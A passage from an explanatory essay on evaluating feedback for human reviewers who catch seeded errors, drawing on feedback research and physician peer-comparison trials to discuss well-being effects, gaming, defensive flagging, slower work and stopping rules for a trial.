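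On average, telling people they had done well was no safer than telling them they had done badly. Both praise and destructive criticism were associated with smaller benefits, which fits the theory because both are about the person. This counts against the phrase "which is excellent" in Maria's report. She could have just written that the reviewer caught 21 of 23 figures copied from the wrong row. But feedback worked better when it came with a goal, which supports her decision to set a target.

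The theory is less certain than the finding that feedback often fails. Kluger and DeNisi called it preliminary, and they could not explain well which features of a task matter. Feedback also did less badly in the clinical trials, where about a quarter of results showed no gain or a loss. Kluger and DeNisi's practical advice is that anyone who introduces feedback should test it instead of assuming that it works, and this doesn't depend on the theory.

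### Peer comparison and well-being

Feedback can leave performance unchanged and still do harm. Reiff, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *When peer comparison information harms physician well-being*, ran a five-month trial with 199 primary care doctors at UCLA Health. Every doctor received a monthly email with their own score for preventive care, such as routine screening. A second group's emails also listed the month's top 25 doctors and the recipient's own rank. A third group received the same comparison, and their clinics' leaders were trained to support them.

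The comparison had no significant effect on how often doctors ordered the recommended care. But doctors who received it without the leadership training were 0.42 standard deviations less satisfied with their jobs than those who saw only their own scores, and they reported more burnout. Their satisfaction was still lower four months after the emails stopped. Among doctors whose leaders had been trained, satisfaction and burnout did not differ significantly from the control group's.

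The reason may be that doctors who received the comparison alone reported feeling less supported by their leaders. When the researchers asked a year later, some doctors called the ranking inappropriate, and others said that a single score couldn't capture good care. The researchers had set out to study performance and did not expect these effects, so this explanation is exploratory.

Another trial found no such harm. Doctor, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician Job Satisfaction After Peer Comparison Feedback*, surveyed 201 clinicians in Boston and Los Angeles after 18 months of a trial on unnecessary antibiotics. Half the clinics in the trial had received monthly emails telling each clinician whether she was a "top performer". The researchers had decided that a drop in job satisfaction of 0.32 points on a five-point scale would matter, equivalent to a third of clinicians lowering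 their rating by one point. Satisfaction was 0.11 points higher among clinicians at the clinics that received emails (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.42), so the researchers could rule out a drop that large.

Doctor and colleagues point to three differences between the trials. Their clinicians had full control over the behaviour, whereas screening also depends on patients. Their emails kept results private, while UCLA's named the best doctors. Any number of their clinicians could be top performers, but UCLA had only 25 places. Two trials can't show which of these differences mattered, but a company can easily copy their trial on all three by reporting on catches and false alarms, keeping each reviewer's result private, and setting a target everybody could reach.

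A company with 40 reviewers probably can't prove that its feedback is harmless. If reviewers' answers varied as much as the clinicians' did, ruling out a drop of 0.32 would take about 120 people in each group, even before allowing for clustering. The company should still ask its reviewers anonymously how they feel about the reports, and take their answers seriously without waiting for statistical significance.

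### Gaming, defensive flagging and slower work

Overseers can also raise their catch rates in ways that make oversight worse. A performance report that shows only catches would count each of these as a success:

| Problem | What the overseer does | Measure that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Learns to recognise seeded errors | Catch rate on real faults and on new kinds of seeded error |
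| Defensive flagging | Flags anything doubtful to avoid blame | False alarm rate and d′ |
| Slower work | Checks fewer outputs, more carefully | Faults caught per hour, and the backlog |

Reviewers can game seeded errors without being dishonest. A reviewer who studies the errors she missed may learn the habits of the person who planted them, or colleagues may warn each other about a particular error. The clearest sign of gaming is a catch rate that rises for seeded errors but not for real faults. If experts reread a tenth of the team's outputs, they would cover about 240 real faults in six months, enough to estimate the team's catch rate on real faults to within about six percentage points. An easier check is to have someone else write a fresh set of errors. If reviewers catch 75% of the usual set but only 60% of the fresh one, and the two sets are equally hard, much of their improvement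 won't carry over to real work.

Reviewers who flag defensively lower their criterion to avoid trouble. A reviewer who expects trouble for each miss, but none for a false alarm, has a reason to flag more. The extra false alarms make more work for whoever has to clear them, so the company should ask those people too. Once most flags are false, the people clearing them may begin to dismiss flags without looking.

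Slower work is the easiest problem to overlook, because the feedback is meant to make reviewers check more carefully. Suppose a reviewer's catch rate rises from 60% to 69%, but she takes 20% longer over each output. In the same hours she checks 417 outputs instead of 500, and these contain about 8.3 faults instead of ten. She catches 5.7 of them, down from six, so the feedback has made things slightly worse if the other 83 outputs go out unchecked. With this gain in catch rate, she can spend up to about 15% longer on each output before she catches fewer faults than she did originally.

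An average time can hide two opposite changes. Kluger and DeNisi describe an experiment in which people had to pick out one light from three. When an experimenter sat beside them, they moved their hands faster but seemed, if anything, slower to decide. A company should record the time spent on sound and faulty outputs separately, because reviewers who rush through outputs that look sound to make time for suspicious ones may miss the less obvious faults.

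### Rules for stopping

The company should decide before the trial what results would make it stop the trial, because managers who have paid for a programme will find reasons to continue. It should act on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. Witt and colleagues tracked deaths, readmissions, long hospital stays and a dangerous gut infection among patients with pneumonia or urinary infections, in case doctors withheld antibiotics that patients needed. Partway through the study, two of the researchers reviewed every death in hospital.

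Their results show why statistical significance is a poor test for harm. The share of these patients who died in hospital was 1.6% before the emails and 1.7% afterwards, but after adjustment the odds ratio was 1.69 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 2.85). The paper reports this as no significant difference. The emails probably didn't cause any deaths, since they hardly changed prescribing. Still, a possible rise that large deserves investigation, whether or not it is statistically significant.

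For the 40 reviewers, the rules might be:

- **Pause immediately** if a seeded error reaches a customer.
- **Pause and investigate** if the feedback group's false alarm rate is more than two points above the control group's for two months in a row.
- **Pause and investigate** if the feedback group's catch rate is at least five points below the control group's after three months. If feedback had no effect, chance alone would trigger this rule in about one trial in nine, which is a fair price for noticing real harm early.
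- **Stop at the planned end** if the likely gain is worth less than the time that reviewers, experts and analysts spend on the programme.

The last rule would have applied in Atlanta. The reports took data scientists and engineers a lot of time. Witt and colleagues advise against continuing the reports unchanged and suggest having specialists talk to the doctors who repeatedly prescribe the most.

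A company can check for harm every month, but it should judge the benefit only once, on a date it chose at the start of the trial. If it tests for a significant benefit at five points during the trial and stops as soon as it finds one, its chance of declaring useless feedback a success rises from 5% to about 14%.
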